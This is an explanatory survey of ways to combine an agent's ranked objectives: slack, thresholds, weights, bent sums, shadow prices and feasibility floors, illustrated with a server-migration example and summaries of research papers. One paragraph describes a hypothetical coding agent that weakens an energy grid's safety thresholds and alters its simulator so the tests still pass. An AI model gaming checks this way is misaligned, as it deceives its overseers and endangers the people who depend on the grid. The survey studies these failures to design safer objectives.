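A principal may find it easier to say what result would be good enough than how far the agent may fall short of the best. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a journey, where slack corresponds to "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" and a threshold to "in 30 minutes". Under thresholded ordering, the agent replaces each result $V_i$ with $\min(V_i, \tau_i)$, where $\tau_i$ is the threshold, so all results above the threshold count the same. It then ranks plans strictly.

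With a threshold of 0.95 on the migration's chance of success, wiping the server and copying the logs tie, and the agent copies the logs. Suppose a network problem then lowers that chance to 0.79 if the agent wipes the server, 0.78 if it copies the logs and 0.70 under the third plan. No plan now reaches 0.95, so the agent with the threshold ranks strictly and wipes the server, while an agent with a slack of 0.02 still copies the logs. A threshold therefore stops protecting the lesser task when no plan reaches it. This is sensible if a chance below 0.95 is an emergency. Otherwise it is wasteful, because copying the logs still lowers the migration's chance of success by only 0.01.

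### The agent that never arrives

Thresholds and slack both cause trouble when a learning agent applies them one action at a time. Tercan and Prabhu study thresholded lexicographic Q-learning, in which the agent keeps the actions whose learned values are good enough on the first objective. In their small maze, the goal is two moves from the start, but the straight route crosses a penalty square. A four-move detour avoids it. A move into the outer wall leaves the agent where it is. The first objective is to reach the goal, which brings a reward, and the second is to avoid penalties, so the detour is the obvious answer.

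With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the straight route from the start is worth 0.9 on the first objective, and the detour is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If the threshold is 1, only the final move into the goal meets it. Everywhere else, no action meets the threshold, so the agent pursues the first objective alone and walks across the penalty square. Lowering the threshold doesn't help in the original version of the algorithm, which caps each value at the threshold before discounting it, so every earlier move still falls short.

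Tercan and Prabhu note that slack leads to a similar contradiction. The slack has to be at least 0.9 − 0.729 = 0.171 to allow the first step of the detour. That much slack also allows walking into the wall, which wastes only one move and is worth 0.81, a loss of 0.09. Neither standing still nor taking the detour incurs a penalty, so the two tie on the second objective, and the agent may stay at the start forever.

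Removing the discount makes this worse. Every move that keeps the goal reachable then has the full value, so the agent never has to reach it, and the algorithm never checks whether the plan as a whole does. An agent told to migrate the records "at some point" could likewise postpone the migration indefinitely, whereas a deadline of 18:00 would eventually lower the value of further delay.

Whether the algorithm fails depends on the kind of objectives. Earlier researchers had found that it works when the second objective is to finish quickly, which pushes the agent towards the goal. They had also found that it fails when reward for the first objective builds up along the way, because the algorithm doesn't account for reward the agent has already collected.

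Tercan and Prabhu's own method judges the whole plan. It improves the first objective until that reaches its threshold, then improves the second, but only through changes that don't reduce the first. It finds these changes by computing a gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which a small change to the plan improves that objective most. It then turns the second gradient toward the first until the angle between them is below a chosen limit. In a maze where reaching the goal came first, four of ten training runs produced an agent that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When avoiding penalties came first, seven did. An agent can therefore learn the detour, but these runs hardly show that it can do so reliably.

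### Training without thresholds

*LPPG-RL* (2026) keeps the gradients and drops the thresholds, which have to match the scale of each reward and take repeated tuning. For tasks with gradients $g_1, \dots, g_M$ in order of priority, it looks for the direction $d$ that is closest to the last gradient and harms none of the others:

$$\min_d \|d - g_M\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i^{\top} d \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i < M.$$

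Often no useful direction satisfies all the constraints, or the agent gets stuck because it practises mainly the easy lower tasks. So before each update the algorithm picks a random number $N$ and considers only the top $N$ tasks. If it still finds no useful direction, it drops the lowest of these tasks and tries again. The agent therefore regularly trains on the important tasks alone.

In experiments on a simulated map, an agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and then reach a goal. Tercan and Prabhu's method scored 714 on the goal and Skalse and colleagues' algorithm scored 740, but both hit the obstacle, with penalties of 19 and 20. LPPG-RL avoided the obstacle but scored only 427 on the goal. When there were two goals in order of priority, LPPG-RL was the only method to complete every task, scoring 587 on the first goal and 459 on the second. Without the random selection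 of tasks, it reversed the priority of the two goals, scoring 199 on the first and 604 on the second.

LPPG-RL needs no tuned threshold because its default slack is zero. To a first approximation, no update may make a higher-priority task worse, so the method enforces a strict ranking. An agent that had learned to wipe the server would never switch to copying the logs, because the switch lowers A by 0.01. The method makes a ranking easier to learn, but it does not determine how much of the top task a lesser one is worth. It also assumes that the priority order stays fixed.

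### Slack as a budget for avoiding side effects

Sometimes the second objective is to avoid damage that nobody mentioned when assigning the task. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, let the agent use slack on its assigned task to reduce side effects, which are changes to the world that the task did not require. Their standard example is a robot that pushes a box across a room and dirties a rug, because its designers never put the rug into its model. A user might accept a slightly slower delivery to keep the rug clean, but might prefer a dirty rug to a delivery that takes ten times as long.

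*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (2022), a fuller account by the same researchers, explains how to calculate the slack. The agent first computes its best expected result on the task. It then disables every action that has a side effect and recomputes the result. The difference is the smallest slack that avoids all side effects. If no plan can complete the task without them, the slack is infinite. On the server, disabling the immediate wipe lowers the best result on A from 0.99 to 0.98, so saving the logs requires a slack of 0.01.

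In the tests, the agent did not know the side effects beforehand. It learned them from simulated human feedback or by exploring, then planned again within its slack. In one set of problems, the robot pushed a box across a 15-by-15 grid, with a penalty of 10 on some surfaces and 5 on others. In another set, a car could drive fast at a cost of 1 per move or slowly at a cost of 2. Driving fast through a puddle brought a penalty of 10 if pedestrians were nearby and 5 if not.

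Asking 500 questions about randomly chosen actions was enough for the agent to avoid much of the penalty, provided the answers gave exact penalties or rejected every harmful action. When the answers rejected only severely harmful actions, the agent never learned about the mildly harmful ones. Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated amount. Penalties tended to fall as the slack increased, while the average cost of the assigned task changed very little. For box-pushing problems in which some damage was unavoidable, they set the slack at 15% of the expected task cost, because the calculated slack in the other problems had usually been within that limit.

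These results cover mild side effects that appear immediately after an action. The agent would not notice that losing the logs was harmful until it began the report, unless someone had told it beforehand. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to teams of agents whose actions cause damage only in combination.

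Saisubramanian and colleagues also point out that their agent uses the whole slack even for a tiny improvement. Suppose a slack of 25% leaves an expected penalty of 3, and a slack of 50% removes it. An agent with the larger slack gives up the additional 25% of its task to avoid that penalty, just as the server agent with a slack of 0.10 gives up 0.08 of A for 0.15 of B. To stop earlier, the agent would need an exchange rate between the tasks, which a weighted rule provides.

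### A different slack for each lesser task

In all these models, the top task has a single slack that applies to every task below it. *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* (Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2022) instead arranges the objectives in a network without loops and attaches a separate slack to each link between two objectives. A principal could then let the migration lose 0.05 for the sake of a report to a regulator, but nothing for routine statistics.

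They tested the idea on a real robot in a household. The robot had to monitor one region, stay out of another and reach a goal quickly, in that order of priority. The rewards were +1 for each time step in the monitored region, -1 for each step in the forbidden region and -1 for each step before reaching the goal. With no slack, the robot favoured monitoring and went through the forbidden region. With a slack of 100 on the link from monitoring to avoidance, it stayed out of the forbidden region on its way to the goal.

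The demonstration confirms that changing one number can redirect a physical robot. It is weaker evidence about limited sacrifices, because a slack of 100 allows a single decision to sacrifice as much as a hundred steps of monitoring. In simulations with four networks and a range of slack values, Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues found that giving the higher objectives more slack generally lowered results on those objectives and raised results on the ones below.

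### Choosing the size of the slack

Slack is measured in the same unit as the top task, so its size should depend first on how much a loss on that task harms the principal. A ten-second delay matters little on a drive home but a great deal in an ambulance. The harm can also change during a task. Wray and colleagues suggest that a factory might allow no loss of quality at critical stages of production and some loss at others. In their driving example, a tired driver gets no slack.

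The slack should also exceed the error in the agent's estimates. If the estimates are uncertain by 0.02, an agent with a slack of 0.01 can't reliably tell a permitted loss from a forbidden one. The principal should also fix the starting point from which the agent measures the loss. If the agent recalculates its best attainable result whenever a new request arrives, a slack of 0.02 lets the migration fall from 0.99 to 0.97, then to 0.95, and so on. If the agent always measures from the value at the start of the afternoon, the 0.02 limit applies to the total loss from all the requests.

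The rule does not make the slack depend on how much the lesser task gains. A principal who mainly wants the report to remain possible can set a floor for it and use slack only to limit how much efficiency the migration loses in meeting that floor.

Saisubramanian and colleagues leave the decision to the user whenever side effects are unavoidable or the calculated slack is more than the user will tolerate. That seems right more generally, because the principal bears the loss on the top task and a ranking doesn't show how large a loss is acceptable. The agent can still work out what each amount of slack would achieve. For the server, it could tell the company that a loss of 0.01 on the migration gives a 0.80 chance of the report, and that a further loss of 0.08 raises that chance to 0.95. Any slack from 0.01 to just under 0.09 leads to the same plan, so the company can answer without choosing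 an exact figure.

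## Weighted sums: an exchange rate between tasks

Under a weighted rule, unlike ranking with slack, every loss on the top task counts. The principal gives each task a fixed weight $w_i$, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest weighted sum of results:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i w_i V_i^{\pi}.$$

Only the ratio between the weights matters, so task A can have a weight of 1 and task B a weight of $w$. For the server, the sums are 0.99 for wiping at once, $0.98 + 0.80w$ for copying the logs and $0.90 + 0.95w$ for writing the report first. Copying overtakes wiping at $w = 0.0125$, where the $0.80w$ gained on B equals the 0.01 lost on A. Writing the report first overtakes copying at about $w = 0.53$, where the further $0.15w$ gained on B equals the further 0.08 lost on A. The company doesn't need a precise figure for $w$, because copying the logs scores highest across the roughly fortyfold range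 between those two values.

The weight $w$ is an exchange rate between the tasks. With $w = 0.1$, a percentage point on the report (B) is worth a tenth of a point on the migration (A). The agent gives up one point of A to gain eighty points of B, because those are worth eight points of A. It doesn't give up eight more points of A to gain another fifteen of B, because those are worth only one and a half.

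Strict ranking can't express such a rate or take account of how many reports are at stake. A weighted agent that gives each report a weight of 0.005 wipes the server if only one report depends on the logs. If ten do, their combined weight is 0.05, and the agent copies the logs. The rule also satisfies continuity. With $w = 0.1$, completing both tasks is worth 1.1 and the migration alone is worth 1, so a certain migration is as good as a gamble with about a 0.91 chance of both tasks and a 0.09 chance of neither. If the company forbids the immediate wipe, the agent with slack changes its plan, but a weighted agent that was going to copy the logs still copies them.

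### When weights can imitate a ranking

If there are finitely many plans, a large enough weight on A makes the agent choose as it would under strict ranking. If B has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of $M$, copying the logs gains 0.80 on B and loses $0.01M$ on A, so the agent wipes the server whenever $M$ is above 80.

The ratio must grow as the differences on A shrink. If copying lowered the chance of a successful migration by only 0.001, $M$ would have to exceed 800, or 8,000 for a difference of 0.0001. The principal therefore needs to know the smallest relevant difference in advance, just as Nayebi's weights depend on the smallest penalty that no task reward may outweigh. Large weights also magnify errors. At $M = 8{,}000$, an error of 0.0001 in the estimate for A shifts the sum by 0.8, as much as the whole gain on the report.

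Even a huge weight on the top task can't reproduce the complete order that strict ranking gives to plans. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward function, which is what most learning agents maximise, can express a rule for combining several rewards only if the rule amounts to a fixed weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict ranking, maximising the worst result, and maximising one result subject to a minimum on another. They require the reward to rank all plans correctly, not just put the best one first, because a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best plan and has to choose among imperfect ones.

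The server example shows why the full order is harder to reproduce. An agent that writes the report first with probability 0.1, and otherwise wipes the server, has a 0.981 chance of success on A and a 0.095 chance on B. Strict ranking puts this gamble above copying the logs, which has a 0.98 chance on A, but a weighted sum does so only if $M$ exceeds 705. Other gambles exceed 0.98 on A by even less without gaining much on B, so no finite $M$ matches strict ranking in every comparison.

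### Plans that no weight selects

Suppose the network is too slow for a full copy of the logs, and the only intermediate plan is a partial copy, with a 0.94 chance of success on A and 0.40 on B. This plan is *undominated*, meaning no other plan is at least as good on both tasks and better on one. Yet the agent won't choose it at any weight. The partial copy scores higher than wiping the server only if $0.40w$ exceeds 0.05, so $w$ must be above 0.125. It scores higher than writing the report first only if $0.55w$ is less than 0.04, so $w$ must be below 0.073. As the weight increases, the agent switches directly from wiping the server to writing the report first. An agent with a slack of 0.05 would make the partial copy.

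*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi with limited time before it has to recharge. It can serve three rides in one neighbourhood, two in another, or one in each. No choice of weights makes the taxi serve both neighbourhoods. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026), which proposes a way for exploring robots to weigh information against danger, acknowledges that some useful intermediate routes can likewise be out of reach however the robot's designers adjust the weight.

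Whether this is a fault depends on what the principal wants. The partial copy gives up five points of A for forty of B. Writing the report first gives up four more points of A for another fifty-five of B. A company with a constant exchange rate that accepts the first trade should like the second even more, so it has no reason to stop at the partial copy. But a company may mind the ninth point of risk to its records much more than the first, and no fixed weight can express that preference.

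### Many small tasks, and the units they come in

Suppose twenty colleagues each ask the agent for a small favour during the migration, and each favour has a weight of 0.01. Doing all twenty lowers the migration's chance of success by 0.15, from 0.99 to 0.84. The favours add 0.20, which is more than the 0.15 lost, so the agent does them. This is the right choice if the favours really are worth that much to the company. More likely, whoever chose the weight was thinking of a single favour. With a slack of 0.02, the agent could not have lowered the migration's chance of success by more than 0.02, however many colleagues asked.

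One lesser task can have the same effect if the agent collects its reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can reach a valuable final goal but must then spend a long time in an ordinary state before earning more reward. If the designers add even a small reward for an intermediate step, an agent that maximises its average reward stays at that step and never reaches the goal. Similarly, an agent rewarded for every page of the report might keep adding pages and never carry out the migration.

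The effect of a weight also depends on the units in which the tasks are measured. With a weight of 0.01 on B and both tasks measured from 0 to 1, the agent wipes the server. If someone then records the report's chance of success as a percentage, so that 0.80 becomes 80, but doesn't change the weight, the three sums become 0.99, 1.78 and 1.85, and the agent writes the report first.

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, measured how much such changes matter in small simulated worlds. In one, called Doors, an agent could take a long corridor to its goal or a shortcut through doors. It received one reward for arriving quickly and a separate "alignment" reward for not leaving doors open. They scored it with 50 points for arriving, minus one per move, and a hidden penalty of 10 for leaving a door open. After training on the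 plain sum of the two rewards, the agent left doors open and scored 25. When they multiplied the alignment reward by 10, it closed them and scored 43. Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, in *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, call this the calibration problem and consider some choice of relative scale unavoidable. Minutes, money and broken bottles have no natural common scale, unlike probabilities of success.

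### Tasks missing from the sum

If the company forgets to mention the report, its weight is zero. The agent then has no reason to save the logs, even when it could do so with no loss on its other tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes the same failure in language models, which can behave optimally for the stated goal and still miss easy improvements on the real one if training leaves out part of the intended reward.

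An agent with a strong incentive to improve the listed tasks may make the unlisted ones worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a principal who cares about $L$ attributes of the world but can name only some of them. The principal's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute. A constraint $C(s) \le 0$ limits what is attainable, and because $C$ also rises with every attribute, more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible value $b_i$. Instead of $U$, the agent maximises a proxy that increases with each named attribute and does not depend on the rest.

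Their first theorem is that if the agent settles on a final state, every unnamed attribute $k$ is at its minimum $b_k$. Otherwise the agent could reduce that attribute a little and use the freed resources to increase a named one. In the main theorem, the principal's utility eventually falls below any level one cares to specify. This requires two conditions:

- For every utility level $u$, the set of attainable states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
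- At least one unnamed attribute must be able to fall far enough for its loss to outweigh any gain on the named ones.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four values may add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the designers name only revenue and engagement quality, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. Total utility rises at first, then declines as the system keeps reducing diversity and community well-being.

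The second condition determines how far these results apply to the server. A report's chance of success can't fall below zero, so the company can lose at most one report by forgetting it. Customer data or safety equipment that nobody mentioned could be worth far more than the migration. The model also assumes that more of a named attribute is always better. An agent that was certain to finish by 18:00 would have no use for extra resources, but one that maximises its chance of success can nearly always use them to raise that chance by another 0.0001.

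Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse three remedies, also assuming that $U$ and $C$ are smooth, with diminishing returns and rising costs. If the agent keeps every unnamed attribute exactly as it was, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is difficult because the agent has to leave alone many things that nobody has written down.

Alternatively, the principal can update the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this gains nothing, since an agent that destroys a great deal for a tiny improvement has to be switched off immediately. It does work if the agent never wastes resources, changes the world slowly compared with the updates, and leaves the principal able to make them. The principal then names the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*,

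$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the utility gained per unit of the shared constraint used up. Improvement is guaranteed until too many attributes tie for the highest sensitivity. Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. If the agent leaves unnamed attributes alone, and each new proxy names the most and the least sensitive ones, the process converges to the best attainable state.

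In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that no practical list would be long enough for very capable agents. They prove that a fixed objective based on outcomes is safe only if it conveys an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. In their example, a coding agent maintains an energy grid's software and is scored on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so its code still passes. The main theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, which is hard to accept for ordinary tasks. A second theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting how hard the agent optimises, for instance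 by keeping it close to harmless default behaviour, and prove that the right limit can do better than the default alone.

### Bending the sum

Several of these failures arise because each additional unit of a result counts as much as the last. A concave function makes early gains count for more than later ones. If the agent adds the square root of B's chance of success instead of the chance itself, with $w = 0.1$, the sums are 0.990 for wiping the server, 1.003 for the partial copy and 0.997 for writing the report first. The agent now chooses the partial copy, which it would not have chosen under any weight before.

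Smith and colleagues tested several functions of this kind. The most successful transforms each result $x$ before adding:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The function gives diminishing returns for gains and penalises losses exponentially more as they grow, so the sum behaves like a softened version of maximising the worst result. In Doors, an agent using this function scored 43 without any rescaling. In a task with breakable bottles, it scored 36, against 27 for the plain sum. It failed in Sokoban, scoring 4 against 40 for a rule with a threshold on the alignment reward. In that task, the agent has to move a box out of its way, and the quickest method pushes the box irreversibly into a corner. Smith and colleagues also expected their function to handle changes of scale better than the threshold, but the results were mixed.

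The function would do little for the server, because the logarithm is almost a straight line between 0 and 1. There is still no weight at which the agent makes the partial copy. The twenty favours also still outweigh the migration, adding about 0.14 to the transformed sum while the migration loses 0.08. To prevent small tasks from outweighing a large one, the principal has to apply the curve to their total rather than to each result separately, as Lazar and Lee-Stronach's bounded values do. When there are many objectives, a very cautious function may keep the agent from ever acting, because almost any action harms at least one of them. Smith and colleagues suggest that this could be a good time to ask a human.

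Multiplying the task results protects each task from neglect more strongly than a bent sum does. In the taxi example, Peng and colleagues show that the product favours one ride in each neighbourhood, because the other plans both score zero. This protection is excessive when the tasks differ in importance. A plan with a 0.10 chance of completing the migration and a 0.01 chance of completing the report would beat a plan that is certain to complete the migration but has no chance of completing the report.

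El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, let the principal choose how strongly to bend. Their system scores each objective from 0 (complete failure) to 1 (complete success) and combines $n$ scores with a power mean:

$$\mu_p(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. At $p = 0$ it becomes the geometric mean, which for two objectives is the square root of their product, and as $p$ falls further the lowest score counts for more. With a low $p$, the combined score therefore guarantees a minimum score on every objective. By this formula, two objectives with a combined score of 0.5 at $p = -2$ must each score at least 0.38, whereas an ordinary average of 0.5 could come from a 1 and a 0.

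To give one objective priority, the principal replaces the other's score $x$ with $(x+\delta)/(1+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is an offset, so that complete failure on the lesser task counts as partial success. On the server, with $p = 0$ and no offset, the agent writes the report first. With an offset of 1 on the report, the largest allowed, it copies the logs. The priority is still weak, because the same agent would let the migration's chance of success fall from 0.99 to 0.50 if the report's rose from 0 to 1.

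The measured benefit is mainly faster learning. El Mabsout and colleagues report up to 500% better sample efficiency than Soft Actor-Critic, a standard learning algorithm, so their agent needed far less practice to reach a given score. They also trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop. After 48,000 steps, its average score on the standard reward was 2,289 with the logic and 750 without it. Without the logic, the robot often stood still, which earned about 1,000 points under that reward. They acknowledge that their algorithm scores below its competitors after longer training.

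### A limit on losses is also a price

Slack limits the loss on A, while a weight puts a price on it. The two are closely related. Suppose the agent has to maximise $V_B$ while keeping $V_A$ at or above a level $c$. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a charge $\lambda \ge 0$ for each unit of A:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_B^{\pi} + \lambda\,(V_A^{\pi} - c).$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda c$ is the same for every plan, so the agent maximises a weighted sum in which B has weight $w = 1/\lambda$ relative to A. The value of $\lambda$ that corresponds to the limit is the limit's *shadow price*, which is how much the best result on B would improve per unit if the principal relaxed the limit on A.

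In the original server example, a slack of 0.05 sets $c$ at 0.94 and leads to the coin toss between copying the logs and writing the report first. Lowering $c$ to 0.93 would raise the best result on B from 0.875 to about 0.894, so the shadow price is 1.875. Its reciprocal, about 0.53, is the weight at which a weighted agent rates the two plans equally. The shadow price changes with the slack. Below a slack of 0.01 it is 80, because giving up a little on the top task greatly raises the chance of the report. Above 0.09 it is zero, because writing the report first is already allowed and no plan does better on B.

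If the agent may randomise, every best plan under a limit also maximises some weighted sum. Mixing plans makes every result between theirs attainable, so the range of results has no dents where a weighted sum could miss a best plan. For example, an agent that writes the report first with probability 5/9, and otherwise wipes the server, matches the partial copy's 0.94 chance of success on A and raises the chance on B from 0.40 to 0.53. A randomising agent with a slack of 0.05 would therefore reject the partial copy too. At the matching weight, about 0.095, wiping the server and writing the report first tie, so the agent still needs the limit to settle how often to choose each.

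If the agent can't randomise, the two rules can disagree, and a principal who dislikes coin tosses has a reason to state a limit. Peng and colleagues point out another problem with averages. If an agent tosses a coin to choose between a plan that completes only A and one that completes only B, it has a 0.5 chance of completing each task but never completes both in the same run.

Limits on rare, heavy losses can also be written as penalties. *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions* (2009) shows this for an investor who wants to maximise profit while limiting the average loss in the worst cases. The limit becomes a utility function with an extra penalty, again proportional to a multiplier $\lambda$, on losses beyond a certain point. A principal could likewise penalise an agent for bad afternoons instead of counting only its average result.

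Shadow prices also explain where Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's combined remedy stops. As long as the attributes' sensitivities differ, the principal gains by moving resources from a less sensitive attribute to a more sensitive one. At the best attainable state, all sensitivities are equal, so a little more of the shared resource would be worth the same whichever attribute received it.

A company that finds it easier to set a limit than a weight can use the shadow price to check its limit. At a slack of 0.05, the agent can tell the company that the last point of risk to the migration gained less than two points on the report. If the company would want at least five points for that risk, its slack is too large, and 0.01 would be enough to save the logs.

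## Rules that keep lesser tasks feasible

A company may be unable to say how many points of risk to the migration a report is worth, but still be certain that the agent shouldn't destroy the report's source material to reduce that risk by one point. A feasibility-preserving rule needs only the second judgement. The company sets a floor $f_B$ on the attainable value of the lesser task, B. Until B is done or the company releases the agent from it, the agent does the top task as well as it can without pushing that value below the floor.

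Attainable value needs a slightly narrower definition here. With one hour left and an hour's work to do on each task, B looks feasible, but only because the agent could abandon A. So the agent should consider only $\Pi_A$, the plans that carry A through to its end:

$$V^{*}_{B\mid A}(s) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_A} V_B^{\pi}(s).$$

At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. For every available action, it predicts the states that may come next and their probabilities.
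2. It computes $V^{*}_{B\mid A}$ for each of those states.
3. It discards the action if the probability-weighted average of these values is below $f_B$.
4. Of the remaining actions, it takes the one that is best for A, observes the result and starts again.

The third step averages over outcomes because bad luck can ruin any task. A report with a 0.80 chance of success fails one time in five however careful the agent is, so no plan could keep the attainable value above the floor in every outcome. As long as the current attainable value is at or above the floor, the first action of the plan that reaches that value passes the test.

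On the server, a floor of 0.50 rules out the immediate wipe, which leaves B at zero. Copying the logs leaves B at 0.80, and writing the report first leaves it at 0.95. Both meet the floor, and copying is better for A, so the agent copies. Once the copy exists, wiping the old server no longer harms the report, so the agent returns to the migration and writes the report afterwards. Any floor above zero and up to 0.80 leads to the same plan.

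An agent with slack may do less or more than this. With a slack of 0.005 it wipes the server, and with a slack of 0.10 it writes the report first. It does as well as it can on B within a limit on how much it loses on A. An agent with a floor instead maximises A while keeping B above a minimum, so it stops making sacrifices as soon as the report is safe enough. When the network is too slow for a full copy, an agent with a floor of 0.40 also makes the partial copy, which an agent using a weight would not choose at any weight.

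Testing each action separately also prevents a gamble that an average would allow. If the floor applied only to the plan as a whole, the agent could wipe the server with probability 0.375, losing the logs, and copy them otherwise. That plan would average exactly 0.50 on B and about 0.984 on A. Under the action-by-action test, the agent can never wipe the server before copying the logs.

An agent can keep a lesser task, B, feasible without doing it right away. It can continue with its top task, A, and postpone B until any further delay would push B's feasibility below the required minimum. The agent can often use scheduling theory to calculate that point exactly. If neither task has a deadline, it may be able to postpone B indefinitely.

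### Tasks that are feasible only one at a time

Suppose that A is complete, four hours remain, and two lesser tasks, B and C, need three hours each. Either task can be finished, but not both. An agent that tests the feasibility of each task separately can spend an hour on B, because the three remaining hours are enough for C. It can then spend an hour on C, because B needs only two more. Now two hours remain, and each task needs two hours. Working on either task makes the other infeasible, and waiting makes both infeasible.

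If the agent had looked for a single plan that completes both tasks, it would have known at the start that it had to give one up, and it could have finished the other with an hour to spare. This joint test matters even more while A is still running, because it requires the migration to leave six hours of the agent's time, whereas separate tests require only three.

The way an agent does one task can make another impossible, even when it has plenty of time. Khan and Lespérance's *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language* describes an agent with a blue, a yellow, a green and a red block. It can stack one block on another but can't take a stack apart. It wants the green block on any block that isn't yellow, and the blue block on any block that isn't red. Putting green on blue would achieve the first goal and putting blue on green would achieve the second, but either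 stack makes the other goal impossible. To achieve both, the agent should put green on red and blue on yellow.

Khan and Lespérance show that an agent written in a typical language of this kind, with explicit goals and a library of plans, may adopt both bad plans, carry out one and get stuck. A programmer could prevent this by adding conditions to each plan, but they think this is too much work for the programmer and want the agent to do the reasoning itself. In this example, the agent can protect the second goal without giving anything up, because a red base is as good as a blue one.

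A joint test can also be too strict if the agent treats each plan as indivisible. Yao and Logan (2016), in *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents*, describe a Mars rover that has to analyse a rock and upload an image. Analysing the rock overwrites the image in the rover's memory, and transmitting the image turns the rover away from the rock, so completing either task first makes the other impossible. But the rover can do both if it collects the sample and compresses the image before it analyses the sample or transmits the image.

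Their algorithm finds such sequences by simulation. Before every step, it builds a tree of possible next steps across all the goals and tries random continuations. It takes the step whose best continuation completes the most goals. If several steps tie, it picks the one that spreads the completion times most evenly across the goals. In their tests, the algorithm outperformed simpler methods, such as taking turns or finishing goals in order of arrival, on the number of goals achieved, evenness, or both.

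Yao and Logan treat all goals as equally important, though they say that adding priorities would be straightforward. The larger difficulty for a feasibility test is that simulation can't easily show that two tasks are incompatible. If events are predictable, one simulated run that completes both tasks proves that they are compatible, but even a hundred failed runs prove very little, since the agent may have missed a sequence that works. An agent that simulates too few runs will therefore tend to abandon lesser tasks it could still have done.

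### Choosing which tasks to protect

When an agent can't protect every lesser task, it can consider its goals in order of priority. Khan and Lespérance (2010) describe such a procedure in *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*. The agent starts with all the futures it considers possible and keeps those that satisfy its first goal. It then keeps only those that also satisfy the second, and so on. If none of the remaining futures satisfies a goal, the agent skips that goal and moves on to the next.

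In one example, the agent wants to be rich at all times, to get a PhD eventually and to be happy at all times, in that order of priority. The PhD is incompatible with both other goals, so the agent pursues wealth and happiness. It marks the PhD as inactive rather than deleting it. If the agent then goes bankrupt, wealth becomes impossible and the PhD becomes active again. Happiness, which ranks below the PhD, becomes inactive.

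The same procedure works for floors. The agent protects B, then adds C if one plan can keep both above their floors, then D, and so on. For ten lesser tasks this takes ten tests, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024. But a single task can crowd out several others. With four hours left, a four-hour task ranked second displaces two two-hour tasks ranked third and fourth, even if the company would prefer those two. Since Shapiro and colleagues count goals without ranking them, their purchasing agent would keep the larger number of tasks, other things being equal.

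Keeping more tasks often means less certainty of completing them, and Shapiro and colleagues put certainty first. If their agent can't switch to a cheaper laptop, it drops one of its two purchases whenever the budget might not cover both. They acknowledge that a bolder agent would keep both and trust that the budget will suffice. A floor lets the principal choose a policy between these two. With $f_B = 0.50$, the agent protects the printer as long as there is at least a 50% chance that the money will suffice.

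### A cap on the sacrifice

Suppose now that copying the logs is the only way to save the report, and that it would slow the network enough to lower A's chance of success by 0.39, to 0.60. With a floor of 0.50, the agent still has to copy them. Because nothing limits the loss on A, the floor in effect reverses the company's ranking, which put A first and the report second.

The company therefore needs to state a second number, $\delta$, the largest loss on A that the agent may accept in order to protect lesser tasks. Let $F$ be the set of plans that respect the floor. The agent takes the best plan for A within $F$ only if

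$$\max_{\pi \in F} V_A^{\pi}(s_0) \ge V_A^{*}(s_0) - \delta,$$

and otherwise the floor lapses.

| Rule | Original server example | Copying cuts A to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Slack of 0.10 | Write the report first | Wipe the server |
| Floor of 0.50, no cap | Copy the logs | Copy the logs |
| Floor of 0.50, cap of 0.10 | Copy the logs | Wipe the server |

A cap of 0.10 and a slack of 0.10 permit the same loss, but the agent with the cap gives up only as much as the floor requires. In the original example, it loses 0.01, while the agent with slack loses 0.09. A weighted agent with $w = 0.1$ makes the same two choices as the agent with a capped floor. But to set the weight, the company has to know an exchange rate between the tasks. To set the capped floor, it has to know the least it would accept on one task and the most it would lose on the other.

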